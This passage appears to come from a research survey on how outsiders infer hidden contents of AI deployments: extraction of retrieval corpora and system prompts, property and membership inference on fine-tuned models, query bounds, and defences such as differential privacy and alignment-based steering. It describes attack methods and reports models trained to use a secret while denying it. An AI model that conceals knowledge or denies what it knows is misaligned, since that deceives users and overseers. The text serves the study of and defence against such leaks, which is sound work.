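The experiments made the outsider's task easier. The researchers asked the assistant to include context from the material it had retrieved, which few customers would do. When they left out that request, the success rate for the medical conversations fell from 93% to 50%. They also trained the neural network on sentences they had checked against the retrieved passages, which a real outsider could not see.

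A sentence that a general model would not write may also come from the system prompt or the fine-tuning data, or the assistant may have made it up. Asking about the 48-hour rule again in different words would help to rule out an invention, but it would not show whether the rule came from the manual, the system prompt or the fine-tuning data.

### How much ordinary questions can recover

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six ways of extracting the contents of a corpus. Five use prompts that instruct the assistant to repeat the passages it has retrieved. The sixth, a 2025 method called IKEA, uses natural questions about topics likely to be in the corpus, choosing new topics as it goes.

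IKEA recovered less. It usually got a paraphrase, while the direct requests often got the original wording. It also reached fewer passages. On average across four collections, only about a quarter of the passages the system retrieved for IKEA's questions were new, compared with 61% for the best of the other methods. When the researchers made IKEA avoid questions similar to its earlier ones, its share rose to 36%.

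Defences had less effect on IKEA than on the other five methods. A filter that refused suspicious requests blocked most of the other methods' messages but let IKEA's through. Qi and colleagues also tried ignoring passages that did not match the question closely enough. This sharply cut the share of new passages for most of the methods, but IKEA's share rose to 31%, the highest of the six. Some of the other methods rely on strange combinations of words, whereas IKEA's questions resembled the documents as closely as a real customer's would. A stricter cut-off stopped nearly all the methods, including IKEA, but it also withheld relevant passages from genuine users.

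A second comparison was less favourable to IKEA. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave each of six methods 200 requests and counted the different passages the assistant disclosed, as a share of the most that 200 requests could have produced. IKEA's share ranged from 1% to 31%, depending on the model and the collection, while the best method reached 88% in one case. A filter for suspicious intent cut IKEA's share from 13.6% to 0.3% in the one setting where the researchers tried it.

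The two studies probably disagree about filters because they ran IKEA differently. Zhang, Dong and colleagues describe every attack as a question plus an instruction to reproduce passages, and such an instruction is easy to detect. Their measure also requires at least half of a passage to reappear in nearly the same order, so it would miss much of what an outsider could learn from a paraphrase. For example, a customer who reads that the approved roofer charges £85 an hour has learned the rate even if the manual words it differently.

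### Which designs give away more

An assistant discloses a passage only if its search retrieves the passage and its model then reveals it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that multiplying the success rates for these two steps gave a good estimate of the total leakage. For example, one method's requests retrieved about 87% of the possible passages from the Enron emails with Gemini 3 Flash and about 86% with DeepSeek-V3. The total leakage was 72% with Gemini but 0.1% with DeepSeek, because DeepSeek almost never complied with the requests.

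Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more, though the correlation was moderate (0.58) and based on only a dozen or so models. The correlation makes sense for direct requests, since a request to repeat a passage is also an instruction. The choice of model seems to matter less for ordinary questions. Qi and colleagues found that commercial models reproduced more text than open ones when asked directly, but about the same amount in response to IKEA's ordinary questions.

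Some features that improve an assistant also make its documents easier to explore. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that software that rewrites questions before the search helped badly chosen questions reach more of the corpus. Adding a second round of ranking made no clear difference. Summarising the passages before the model saw them reduced leakage considerably, but made the answers less faithful to the documents. Across the systems they tested, the more faithfully an assistant's answers reflected its documents, the more it tended to leak. An insurer that wants its assistant to quote the manual accurately would face the same trade-off.

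How an organisation stores its documents also affects what an outsider can learn. Qi and colleagues compared whole records, passages of fixed length, and short statements linking two things, such as a firm and its hourly rate. The short statements leaked the most private information for their length because they contained no filler. Fixed-length passages leaked the least, partly because they cut explanations in the middle and overlapped. Gao and colleagues had found that converting documents into similar statements almost defeated their test for whether a document was present. Storing documents as short statements could therefore make it harder to tell whether the insurer's manual is in the corpus but easier to collect the rates inside it.

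### What a run of answers adds up to

A series of answers can show a pattern that a single answer would not. Suppose the broker asks the insurer's assistant about roof repairs in 20 towns, and it names a firm in 14 of them but gives only general advice for the other six. The insurer may have no approved roofer in those six towns, which would be useful for a competitor to know. If she asks again every month and a name disappears, the insurer may have dropped that firm. Staff can replace the documents behind the answers at any time, so repeated questions might reveal a change before the insurer announces it.

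An outsider can learn much less from the answers about what the organisation does with a document. The paper on withdrawing flood cover may be a plan for next spring or a proposal that the directors rejected two years ago and nobody deleted. Staff may routinely ignore a rate in the manual. If the corpus holds both the old and the new edition, the assistant might quote either. Comparing answers with decisions can sometimes help. If the answers suggest that the manual requires photographs for claims above £500, but the assistant pays a £700 claim without any, that rule probably does not govern payments.

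Failing to find a document is weak evidence that the organisation doesn't have it. The right passage may have ranked just below the cut-off, or the question may have used the wrong term. The insurer may also let only its staff search certain files, in which case no question from a customer would reach them.

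## What does a fine-tuned model reveal about the data behind it?

A fine-tuned model can reveal proportions in its training data, such as the share of records that come from women. In the most successful experiments, researchers estimated that share to within about one percentage point by having the model produce text and counting the records from women. The method works much less well when the owner has trained the model differently. Nearly all the evidence comes from small open models, not the large commercial ones most businesses rent.

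The effects of fine-tuning last until someone trains the model again, whereas the owner can delete a document from a retrieval corpus at any time. An outsider may learn what the training records have in common without being able to recover any one of them.

### The share of records with a property

Suppose the imaginary insurer fine-tuned its model on 6,000 past customer chats, and the customer was on a low income in 1,800 of them. The share of low-income customers, which researchers call r, is 1,800 divided by 6,000, or 30%. In formal terms, a rule P gives each record a 1 if it has the property and a 0 if it doesn't, and r is the average of these values over all n records:

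r = (P(record 1) + P(record 2) + … + P(record n)) / n

Property inference means estimating r without seeing the records. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same example, of a company that doesn't want to reveal that it mainly serves low-income customers. A rival that learned the insurer's figure might bring out a cheaper policy. Even if the chats never mention income, they contain many clues to it, such as customers asking to pay in instalments or worrying about the excess (the part of a claim they must pay themselves).

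*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines a simpler version of the problem as a game. The owner tosses a coin to choose between two kinds of dataset, say one with 30% low-income customers and one with 50%, and trains a model on it. The outsider then guesses which kind was used. The outsider's advantage is how often they guess 30% when that is right, minus how often they guess 30% when it is wrong. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The game suits an outsider who already has two figures in mind, whereas estimating r requires no prior guess.

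### Training on whole conversations or only on answers

Huang and colleagues built a set of tests called PropInfer from ChatDoctor, a public collection of conversations between patients and doctors. In the main test, the property was the patient's sex, which GPT-4o labelled for each conversation. The researchers dropped conversations where the sex was unclear. They then built training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, three sets for each share, and fine-tuned three open models on them, each with about seven or eight billion weights.

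Every model was trained in two ways. In one, it learned to predict the whole conversation, including the patient's message. In the other, it read the patient's message but learned to predict only the doctor's answer.

The difference matters because the share of women is mostly a property of the messages, where patients usually reveal their sex, for example by mentioning a pregnancy. A model that learns to write the messages as well as the answers has to learn how common each kind of patient is. A model that learns only the answers is always given the message, so it has to learn how to reply to a pregnant woman but not how common pregnant women are. The first model learns P(message, answer), and the second learns P(answer | message), the probability of an answer given a message.

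The insurer could train on the answers alone or on the questions as well. Training on the answers alone is common for systems that answer questions and would be a natural choice for an assistant that only replies to customers.

### Counting invented patients

The simplest attack requires no knowledge of how the owner trained the model. The outsider gives the model the opening of a patient's message and has it write many continuations. Another language model labels the patient in each as female, male or unclear. The outsider discards the unclear ones and estimates r as the share of the rest labelled female. Huang and colleagues used three openings, generated 2,000 texts from each and averaged the three estimates. In a separate check on Llama-3, 500 texts were enough to bring the error below two points.

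This table gives the errors for Llama-3, in percentage points. Each is an average over three models.

| Training | Method | 30% women | 50% women | 70% women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | Sampling and counting | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Whole conversations | Word frequencies | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Whole conversations | Asking the model | 18.0 | 4.0 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
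| Answers only | Sampling and counting | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Answers only | Word frequencies | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| Answers only | Asking the model | 14.3 | 4.9 | 19.9 | 13.0 |
| Either | Always guessing 50% | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |

Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points. For models trained on whole conversations, sampling was about twelve times more accurate than this. For models trained only on answers, it was slightly less accurate than always guessing 50%.

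With the answer-only models, the outsider was probably measuring the original model rather than the training data. Before fine-tuning, 64.2% of the patients that Llama-1 invented were women. After fine-tuning on answers, the outsider's estimates had errors of 36.5, 15.5 and 1.5 points for the three shares of women in the training data. Those errors are consistent with an estimate between 65% and 72% each time, regardless of the true share.

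Training only on answers gives less protection when the answers also reveal the property. In a second test, Huang and colleagues estimated how many of 50,000 conversations concerned mental disorders (5.1%), digestive disorders (12.7%) and childbirth (10.6%), topics that both doctors and patients discuss. With Llama-3 trained on answers alone, the estimates from sampling were off by 1.4, 1.8 and 7.7 points respectively. The first two errors are small in absolute terms, but 1.4 points is more than a quarter of a 5.1% share. The researchers suspect that the childbirth estimate was poor because safety training had discouraged the original model from writing about it. Before fine-tuning, only about 0.3% of the model's texts mentioned childbirth.

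Staff replies could therefore reveal the insurer's share of low-income customers if staff often offered a hardship payment plan. An ordinary customer would still find the attack hard to carry out. The researchers could have the model continue any text, but the insurer's chat software would treat anything the customer typed as a customer's message, so the model would reply to it. The customer would never see the model invent a customer. The replies would also reflect the system prompt and the claims manual, which the models in PropInfer did not have.

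### Learning from shadow models

An outsider who knows more about the training can build shadow models, which imitate the target, to learn how differences in the data affect the output. Huang and colleagues assumed that the outsider knew the original model, the training method and the number of conversations, and had a separate set of similar conversations.

The researchers used the separate set to train five or six shadow models for each of seven shares of women in the training data, from 20% to 80%. Each shadow model generated about 100,000 texts from each opening. The researchers calculated the proportion of texts that contained each word and picked the words whose frequency followed the share of women most closely. They then trained a small program to predict the share from those frequencies, and used it to estimate the target model's share from the same words in its texts.

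For Llama-1 trained on whole conversations, the words that tracked the share of women in the data were obvious ones. "Female" and "her" became more common as the share rose, while "his" and "he" became rarer, and the correlations were all around 0.95 in absolute value. For models trained only on answers, the words included "ovaries" and "spotting", and the correlations were nearer 0.8.

Word frequencies gave the best results on answer-only models, with an average error of 8.8 points for Llama-3. With that accuracy, an outsider could tell whether the insurer's low-income customers were a small minority or a large majority, but not much more. The method was less accurate than simple sampling on whole conversations, perhaps because most words appear in only a few texts, which makes their frequency harder to estimate than the share of women.

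The method also depends on knowing the original model. When the researchers used shadow models built from Llama-3 to attack a Llama-1 model trained only on answers, the error for training sets with 30% and 70% women rose from about 7 points to about 20, no better than always guessing 50%. Using the wrong model made little difference when the training covered whole conversations.

A rival insurer might manage all this, since it has its own chats and could guess which model its competitor rents, but a journalist would struggle to find thousands of insurance chats labelled by income.

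### Why asking the model doesn't work

Huang and colleagues also prompted the models directly for the percentage of patients who were women. Llama-3's errors were large for the 30% and 70% training sets and small for the 50% sets, which would fit a model that output something near half every time. A version of Llama-3 trained on answers about mental disorders was off by an average of 20 percentage points on a true figure of 5.1%. Pythia, the third model, produced no answer.

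There is no reason to expect a model to be able to state that 30% of the patients in its training data are women, because no conversation in the data mentions it. The share is a property of the whole set, and the model learns it as a tendency to produce some texts more often than others. When someone asks for the number, the model writes a plausible one.

A model may also use a fact while denying that it knows it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues deliberately trained models to do this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on 500 personal questions about subjects such as health, with answers that suited a woman, and another copy on answers that suited a man. None of these examples stated the user's sex, and further examples taught the models to deny knowing it. The finished models answered new questions as if they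 knew the user's sex, although the questions gave no hint of it, but denied knowing it when asked directly.

The researchers then gave a smaller model, acting as an auditor, one chance to guess the sex. Two techniques worked best. One supplies the first few words of the assistant's reply, so the model has to finish a sentence it would not have started. The other has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The researchers reason that training in secrecy mostly affects how the model behaves as an assistant and may not carry over when it writes as the user. With these techniques the auditor was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They worked equally well on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that secretly followed encoded instructions. They did much worse on a third group of models hiding a single word, because the training had strongly suppressed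 that word.

These results are better evidence about a model's denials than about what a customer could extract, because chat services don't usually let a customer write part of the assistant's reply or have the model write the customer's side of the conversation. Cywiński and colleagues point out that secrets that arise in longer, messier training may be harder to extract than ones planted in a single round.

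Ordinary answers can still reveal something about the training data. If the insurer's assistant keeps suggesting the cheapest repair and payment by instalments to people who haven't mentioned money, its training chats may have included many customers who were short of money. But the system prompt may equally well have told it to suggest those things, and the assistant denying this would not settle the question.

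### Whether one person's chat was in the data

A customer may care less about totals than about whether the insurer trained its model on her own complaint. Membership inference, which the last section described for documents in a corpus, can also test whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the stronger recent methods.

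An outsider can test whether a particular complaint was in the training data by measuring a model's loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the next word of a text. The outsider measures the loss at every word of the complaint, with both the fine-tuned model and the original. If the complaint was in the training data, the fine-tuned model's loss should be lower.

Earlier methods measured how much better the fine-tuned model predicted a text than the original model did, averaged over the whole text. Chen and colleagues studied 10 million tokens and found that this average is misleading, because the biggest improvements come from vocabulary that the whole field shares. After training on insurance chats, a model would predict "loss adjuster" much better in any insurance chat, including those it had never seen. The evidence that a particular text was in the training data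 is fainter and scattered through the text. The researchers therefore slide a short window along it and record, for each position, only whether the fine-tuned model did better than the original, so that a huge improvement on one technical term counts for no more than a slight improvement elsewhere. They repeat this with windows of several lengths and combine the results.

Across eleven datasets, the method had an average AUC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier method. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of the training records, up from 5.2%. If the customer thinks there is an even chance that her complaint was in the data, a positive result at that threshold would raise the probability to about 94%, but a negative one would lower it only to about 46%.

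She would also need each model's loss on every word of her own text. Someone with a copy of the model's files can calculate this, and some software for running models can return it, but an ordinary chat window does not show it. Chen and colleagues did their detailed analysis on Pythia-2.8B, an open model that is small even by the standards of this research.

### Why differential privacy hides a customer but not the total

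The standard protection against membership inference is differential privacy. An organisation that uses it adds random noise while training the model, so that the result would be nearly the same with or without any one record. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. For any set S of possible results, a training method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

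where ε sets the strength of the protection (smaller is stronger) and δ is a very small allowance for failure.

This guarantee does little to hide the insurer's 30%. Removing one low-income customer from the 6,000 chats changes the share from 30% to 29.99%. Differential privacy makes those two cases hard to tell apart, but it is not guaranteed to hide the difference between 30% and 25%. Suri and Evans point out that most differentially private methods are designed to give totals that are as accurate as possible while protecting each individual, so a method that revealed the 30% would be working as intended.

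An extension called group differential privacy protects several records at once, but the guarantee weakens as the group grows. Hiding the difference between 30% and 25% would mean protecting 300 chats together. If ε is 1 for one chat, the guarantee for 300 chats only limits the ratio between output probabilities to e^300, which gives no practical protection. The insurer could make ε 300 times smaller, but the added noise would ruin the model. Chen and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, reject the approach because it is useful only for groups that are small compared with the dataset.

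In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested differential privacy on small neural networks that predict a person's income from census records. An outsider had to tell whether women made up half of the training records or some other share, and was right 82.5% of the time when the owner used no protection. With differential privacy, accuracy fell to 69.3% at an ε of 1.0 and 73.4% at an ε of 0.12.

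The researchers suspected that the attack did worse only because the outsider's shadow models, which were trained without noise, no longer resembled the target. They trained new shadow models with the same noise as the target, and accuracy rose to 86.4% and 91.5%. An outsider could do this in practice, because organisations often publish the ε they use. Differential privacy probably didn't make the leak larger, although those figures might suggest it did. The researchers also estimated how many records, drawn directly from the training data, would give the outsider as much information as the model did. The estimate was 4.2 records without differential privacy, and 2.9 and 4.8 with it, so the leak stayed roughly the same size.

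There is similar evidence for language models. In *QuanText*, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with differential privacy on tweets and on ChatDoctor conversations, then had it write new ones. They labelled the new texts and counted the labels to estimate proportions in the training data, much as in PropInfer. The estimates stayed close to the true proportions for every ε from 1 to 4. They attribute this to the noise pushing some records one way and some the other, so that it largely cancels out in a total.

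### Changing the data before training

If the insurer knows which figure it wants to hide, it can change that figure in the data. It could drop 2,400 of the 4,200 chats with better-off customers, which would leave 1,800 of each kind and a share of 50%. An outsider who estimated the share perfectly would then learn only that the insurer had balanced its data, but the insurer would lose 40% of its chats.

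Suri and colleagues found this balancing very effective. On the census task, removing records cut the outsider's accuracy from 82.5% to 56.7%, and duplicating records instead cut it to 51.9%, close to guessing. The model's own accuracy fell by less than one point. But balancing could still harm particular groups. On a task that uses X-rays of hands, it changed precision (how often a positive prediction is right) by as much as 20% in opposite directions for different groups.

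Removing records may also leave clues in place. Low-income customers might be younger than the rest, or more likely to rent, and an outsider who knew this could use those traits to infer income levels. Wang and colleagues designed QuanText to address this. It randomly chooses one of several plausible mixtures of traits close to the real one, then has a language model rewrite the records to fit it. As they increased the protection, the outsider's error rose from about 1 point to about 10, while a combined score for how well the new texts resembled the originals fell from 0.85 to 0.77. They tested outsiders who could read the rewritten texts. The insurer would not publish its chats, but it could fine-tune a model on rewritten ones.

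Chen and Ohrimenko offer a formal guarantee in place of these practical fixes. Under distribution privacy, the data owner lists pairs of situations that an outsider must not be able to tell apart, such as 30% and 25% of customers having low incomes, and adds enough noise to make each pair hard to distinguish. In their experiments, this kept published statistics much more useful than group differential privacy did. However, the method protects only published statistics, such as census averages, and does not extend to a trained language model.

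### Changing the model afterwards

Balancing the data doesn't help an insurer that has already trained its model and doesn't want to retrain it from scratch. In 2026, researchers tested two ways of adjusting a model after training.

The PropInfer researchers also proposed a defence. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) applies the training techniques that AI companies use to make models polite and safe. The model's owner picks a harmless target, such as 50% of texts describing women, then has the model generate texts and labels them. If fewer than half describe women, further training rewards the texts that do, and if more than half do, it rewards the others. The researchers tried two standard versions of this training. DPO teaches the model to prefer one text in each pair it is shown, while GRPO scores batches of new texts as training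 proceeds.

They tested both on Llama-1 trained on whole ChatDoctor conversations, and compared them with balancing the data and with changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The errors are in percentage points, and a higher error means better protection. Someone who always guessed 50% would be wrong by about 13 points.

| Defence | Error of sampling and counting | Error of word frequencies |
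|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Balancing the data | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Changing the temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 |

After either kind of alignment, sampling was no better than guessing. Word frequencies still revealed a good deal, because the training corrected the share of women but not the vocabulary. On openings the training hadn't covered, the frequency of "her" still had a correlation above 0.9 with the true share, almost as high as before. An outsider who aligned their own shadow models in the same way might do better still, just as shadow models with matching noise defeated differential privacy.

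Alignment seems to reduce quality only slightly. On ChatDoctor the score for medical answers hardly moved, though this is weak evidence because the model scored just as well before fine-tuning. A test on medical calculations is more convincing. Fine-tuning had raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 17% to 37%, and the aligned models kept nearly all of that gain. Balancing the data or changing the temperature reduced accuracy to between about 30% and 35%. But there was less leakage to prevent in that test, since sampling the undefended model was only slightly better than guessing.

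The owner also has to choose the target carefully, and the defence hides only the figures the owner thinks to steer. In one experiment, the researchers steered two diagnoses towards 5% at the same time. Digestive disorders made up 12.7% of the data, and alignment raised the outsider's error from 0.8 points to between 4 and 5. Mental disorders made up 5.1%, so steering the model towards 5% made the outsider's estimate more accurate than it had been with no defence. An insurer that used a national average as its target would reveal its true figure if its customers happened to be average.

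The other approach is to even out the model's error rates across groups. A model that has mostly seen one group often makes more mistakes with another, so an outsider can compare the error rates to work out which group dominated the training data. In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, Naidu (2026) therefore trains the finished model further on the group it has seen less of, with a penalty whenever its error rates differ between the groups. This training also includes some of the original data so that the model doesn't forget it.

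Naidu proves a limit on what the outsider can gain:

advantage ≤ Δ × W

Here Δ is the largest difference between the groups in how often the model predicts "yes", comparing only people with the same true answer. W, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the two candidate datasets differ in make-up. If the model treats both groups alike, Δ is 0, and the mixture of groups in the data has no effect on how often it predicts "yes". The proof covers that rate, but the outsider in the experiments compared accuracy, which can still differ when the true answer is "yes" more often in one group than in the other.

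For models that predict income from census data, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 14.3% to 2.5%, and the gap between white and non-white people fell from 15.3% to 3.7%. Accuracy gaps also fell in tests on credit records, photographs of faces and short biographies. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the gap rose from an already small 2.0% to 3.4%.

All of these were classifiers that choose between fixed answers, and most were very small. Applying the method to the insurer's assistant would require deciding what counts as a mistake in a conversation. Naidu also did not test it against outsiders who train shadow models and a second program to analyse their outputs. Naidu cites earlier research in which fairness constraints sometimes made membership inference easier, so an insurer that used this method to hide the mix of its customers could make it easier to tell whether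 a particular customer's chat was in the data.

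## How many questions does it take, and how sure can one be?

Six well-chosen claims could be enough to find the insurer's £2,400 limit, if the assistant always follows its rule and the outsider has correctly guessed that the limit is a multiple of £100 no higher than £6,400. Assistants make mistakes, so a careful outsider would need two to five times as many claims. Even then, the outsider would learn only how the assistant behaves, not the exact text behind that behaviour, and often couldn't tell whether the insurer chose the behaviour.

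### Measuring a secret in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A secret with K equally likely values holds

H = log₂ K

bits, which is the number of times one must halve K to reach 1. The insurer's limit has 64 candidates, so it holds six bits. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 and holds about 13.3.

If an outsider starts with H bits of uncertainty about the secret and each answer reveals at most b bits, finding the secret takes at least H / b answers. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) give this rule for assistants connected to a company's private files in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*. The insurer's assistant either pays a claim or refers it to staff, so each claim reveals at most one bit and the outsider needs at least six claims. Exactly six are enough if each claim halves the remaining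 candidates.

| Claim | Decision | Limits still possible | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3,300 | Refers | £100 to £3,200 | 32 |
| £1,700 | Pays | £1,700 to £3,200 | 16 |
| £2,500 | Refers | £1,700 to £2,400 | 8 |
| £2,100 | Pays | £2,100 to £2,400 | 4 |
| £2,300 | Pays | £2,300 or £2,400 | 2 |
| £2,400 | Pays | £2,400 | 1 |

The earlier search for the same limit took 14 claims because the outsider chose them in two batches of seven. Tsai and colleagues prove how much it helps to choose each case after seeing the last answer. With six cases and a single cut-off, halving the remaining range each time always comes within 1/128 of the full range, while any list fixed in advance can be off by 1/14 of the full range or more. If the limit could be any sum up to £6,400, those errors are £50 and about £457.

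A yes-or-no answer reveals a full bit only if the outsider thought both answers equally likely. Starting with a £200 claim would reveal only about 0.12 bits on average, because the assistant would pay it under 63 of the 64 possible limits. But if the assistant tells a customer that her £2,500 claim is £100 over the limit, she learns all six bits at once.

The rule gives only the minimum number of questions, and real searches can need far more. If each of the 104 constants in the skills that Tsai and colleagues hid had 64 plausible values, together they would hold 624 bits. Daydreaming sent 229 tasks to the agent running on Claude Opus 5, so each answer would have had to reveal about 2.7 bits on average to recover them all. An answer that includes a whole spreadsheet could easily do that, yet the copies reproduced only one constant, presumably because most of the tasks did not call for answers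 that would reveal the constants.

### How well real attacks fit the rule

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tested whether the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks. In their system-prompt experiments, an attack had up to 2,000 queries to recover text that overlapped closely with the true prompt. They trained a small model to estimate how many bits each response revealed about whether the attack had succeeded. They then plotted the number of queries against the bits per query on logarithmic scales, where an exact inverse law gives a line with a slope of −1.

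For attacks that adjusted each query to the previous answers, the slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. For attacks that only reworded the same requests, they were between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra leakage hardly helped those attacks. These slopes are averages over system-prompt extraction and two other kinds of attack, and according to the description of the set-up, only the five open models were tested on system-prompt extraction.

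Attackers needed far fewer queries when the service displayed more. They needed about a thousand when they could see only the answer, about a hundred when they could also see the probability of each token, and a few dozen when they could see the model's reasoning. These round figures also cover all three kinds of attack. They measure the recovery of text, so they do not predict how many claims it would take to find a settlement limit. But displaying more would also reduce the number of claims needed at the insurer. If the assistant displayed reasoning that included the figure £2,400, a single claim would be enough.

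Kaneko and Baldwin state their minimum as

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

where N is the number of queries, ε is the acceptable chance of error and I is the number of bits per query. This is a reasonable description of noisy answers, but it can't be a minimum in every case. If the secret is a plain yes or no and the assistant always answers truthfully, one question settles it, whereas the formula gives nearly seven for a 1% chance of error. Their version for K candidates is sound:

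N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1) / I

With 64 candidates, one bit per answer and a 5% chance of error, the bound is at least five queries, compared with six if no mistakes are allowed. *Spore* (2026) uses the first formula to assess an attack that extracts private data and estimates that each query to GPT-5.4 leaked more than one bit.

### When the assistant breaks its own rule

Suppose the insurer's assistant follows its limit only 90% of the time. One answer then misleads the outsider in 10% of cases. If the outsider submits the same kind of claim three times and goes with the majority, the majority is wrong when two or all three answers are wrong:

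3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

The halving search needs all six steps to be right, because one wrong answer rules out the true limit for good.

| Claims at each step | Total claims | Chance that all six steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 53% |
| 3 | 18 | 84% |
| 5 | 30 | 95% |

An answer that is right 90% of the time gives about 0.53 bits of information, so identifying the limit with near certainty takes at least about 12 claims, whatever the method. A search that repeated only the doubtful steps would need fewer than 30.

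These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. If the assistant misreads claims that list VAT on a separate line, it will probably misread all three, and the outsider will get the same wrong answer each time. Changing the wording, town and date between claims makes a shared mistake less likely, but any of these changes might itself affect the decision.

### Designs that no question can separate

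Asking more questions reduces chance errors, but it cannot distinguish two hidden skills that always produce the same distribution of answers. The proof by Tsai and colleagues, mentioned at the start, works through a conversation step by step.

Before any answer arrives, the outsider has nothing to go on, so the first question is the same whichever skill the service uses. The first answer has the same probabilities under both skills, and so does the outsider's choice of second question, which depends only on that answer. The same argument applies at every later step. The whole conversation is therefore equally likely under either skill, and so is the outsider's final guess. Let p be the probability that the outsider names the first skill and q the probability that they name the second. If the two skills were equally likely at the outset, the chance of being right is

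½ × p + ½ × q ≤ ½

because p and q cannot add up to more than 1. Seeing the execution trace, or running an identical agent without the skill, does not help if the two skills also leave the same trace.

Designs that are merely similar can also be hard to tell apart. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained software on conversations held under two system prompts, then had it identify which prompt was behind a new conversation. It was right nearly 99% of the time when one prompt was a two-sentence summary of the other, but less than 80% of the time when one was a paraphrase of the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

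In practice, the greater danger is that some question would separate two designs but nobody has asked it yet. Suppose one design pays claims up to £2,400, while another pays up to £2,000 before VAT. If every repair bill so far has included VAT at 20%, the two have agreed on every claim. A £2,200 bill from a small builder who doesn't charge VAT would separate them, because the first design would pay it and the second would refer it.

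Someone who claims to have found the insurer's process has therefore found, at best, a process that would produce the decisions they saw. They cannot tell whether the insurer set the limit to deter fraud or to save staff time. They also learn nothing about what staff do with a claim after the assistant refers it to them, which may be the larger part of the process.

### Whose choice was it?

A behaviour may come from the operator's instructions, a habit of the underlying model, chance or a recent update. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a controversial question. It was easy to believe that xAI had instructed it to do so, since Musk had tried to shape the chatbot's politics, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering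 questions*.

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced Grok's searches for Musk's views at the first attempt, by asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Grok also repeated its system prompt on request, which did not mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned who built it and who owned the company, and that when a user asked for its opinion, its reasoning often led it to look up the owner's.

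The behaviour also varied. In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and gave the opposite answer. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it produced a long comparison of the arguments. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison had, and added a line to the prompt telling the model not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Willison could see the searches and read the prompt, but someone who saw only the final answers might well have concluded that a secret instruction existed.

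Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that answers alone cannot always reveal the source of a behaviour. Suppose a model would recommend roofer A 30% of the time and roofer B 70% of the time. An operator's software can double A's probability and multiply B's by four sevenths, so that customers hear A 60% of the time. Customers of another operator could see the same pattern without any such adjustment, because its model was trained to favour A.

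A suitable adjustment exists for any pattern of answers, as long as the original model gives each answer some probability. Camargo argues that hidden prompts, retrieved documents and fine-tuning can overlap in the same way, but the proof covers only adjusted probabilities. The proof shows what is possible, and Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider secretly adjusts its answers.

### Checks that narrow it down

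An outsider can ask the underlying model the same question without the insurer's additions, much as the broker compared the assistant with a general chatbot. If the two answers agree, the insurer may still have a rule, since its manual may require what the model would do anyway.

The outsider must first know which model the assistant runs on. White and colleagues identified the model from a few turns of ordinary conversation with 98% accuracy, and distinguished two sizes of the same model 95% of the time. But their software chose from only six models and needed roughly 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt. They could not check it on commercial assistants because these do not disclose their models.

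Even with the right model, the comparison shows only the combined effect of everything the insurer and its suppliers added. Linking a difference to one skill requires matched runs with and without that skill, which few customers can arrange.

Repeating a question helps to rule out chance. If the insurer's assistant recommends roofer A in six answers out of ten and the bare model does so in three out of ten, the difference could easily be luck. If the counts were 60 and 30 out of a hundred, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

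An update in the middle of an investigation can look like an exception to a rule. If the insurer raises its limit to £3,000 between the third claim and the fourth, the answers the outsider receives will contradict one another or, worse, agree on a wrong figure. The simplest precaution is to record the date of each answer and repeat some of the early questions at the end.

White and colleagues offer a more general check, which compares conversations and estimates whether the same model and prompt produced them. It works on prompts that were not in its training data. The AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each side and 0.94 with 50. When they tested it on the public assistants of five airlines, after removing the airlines' names, the destinations and the first message, the AUC was 0.93 with 50 conversations. Different airlines' assistants probably differ more than one assistant does before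 and after a small update.

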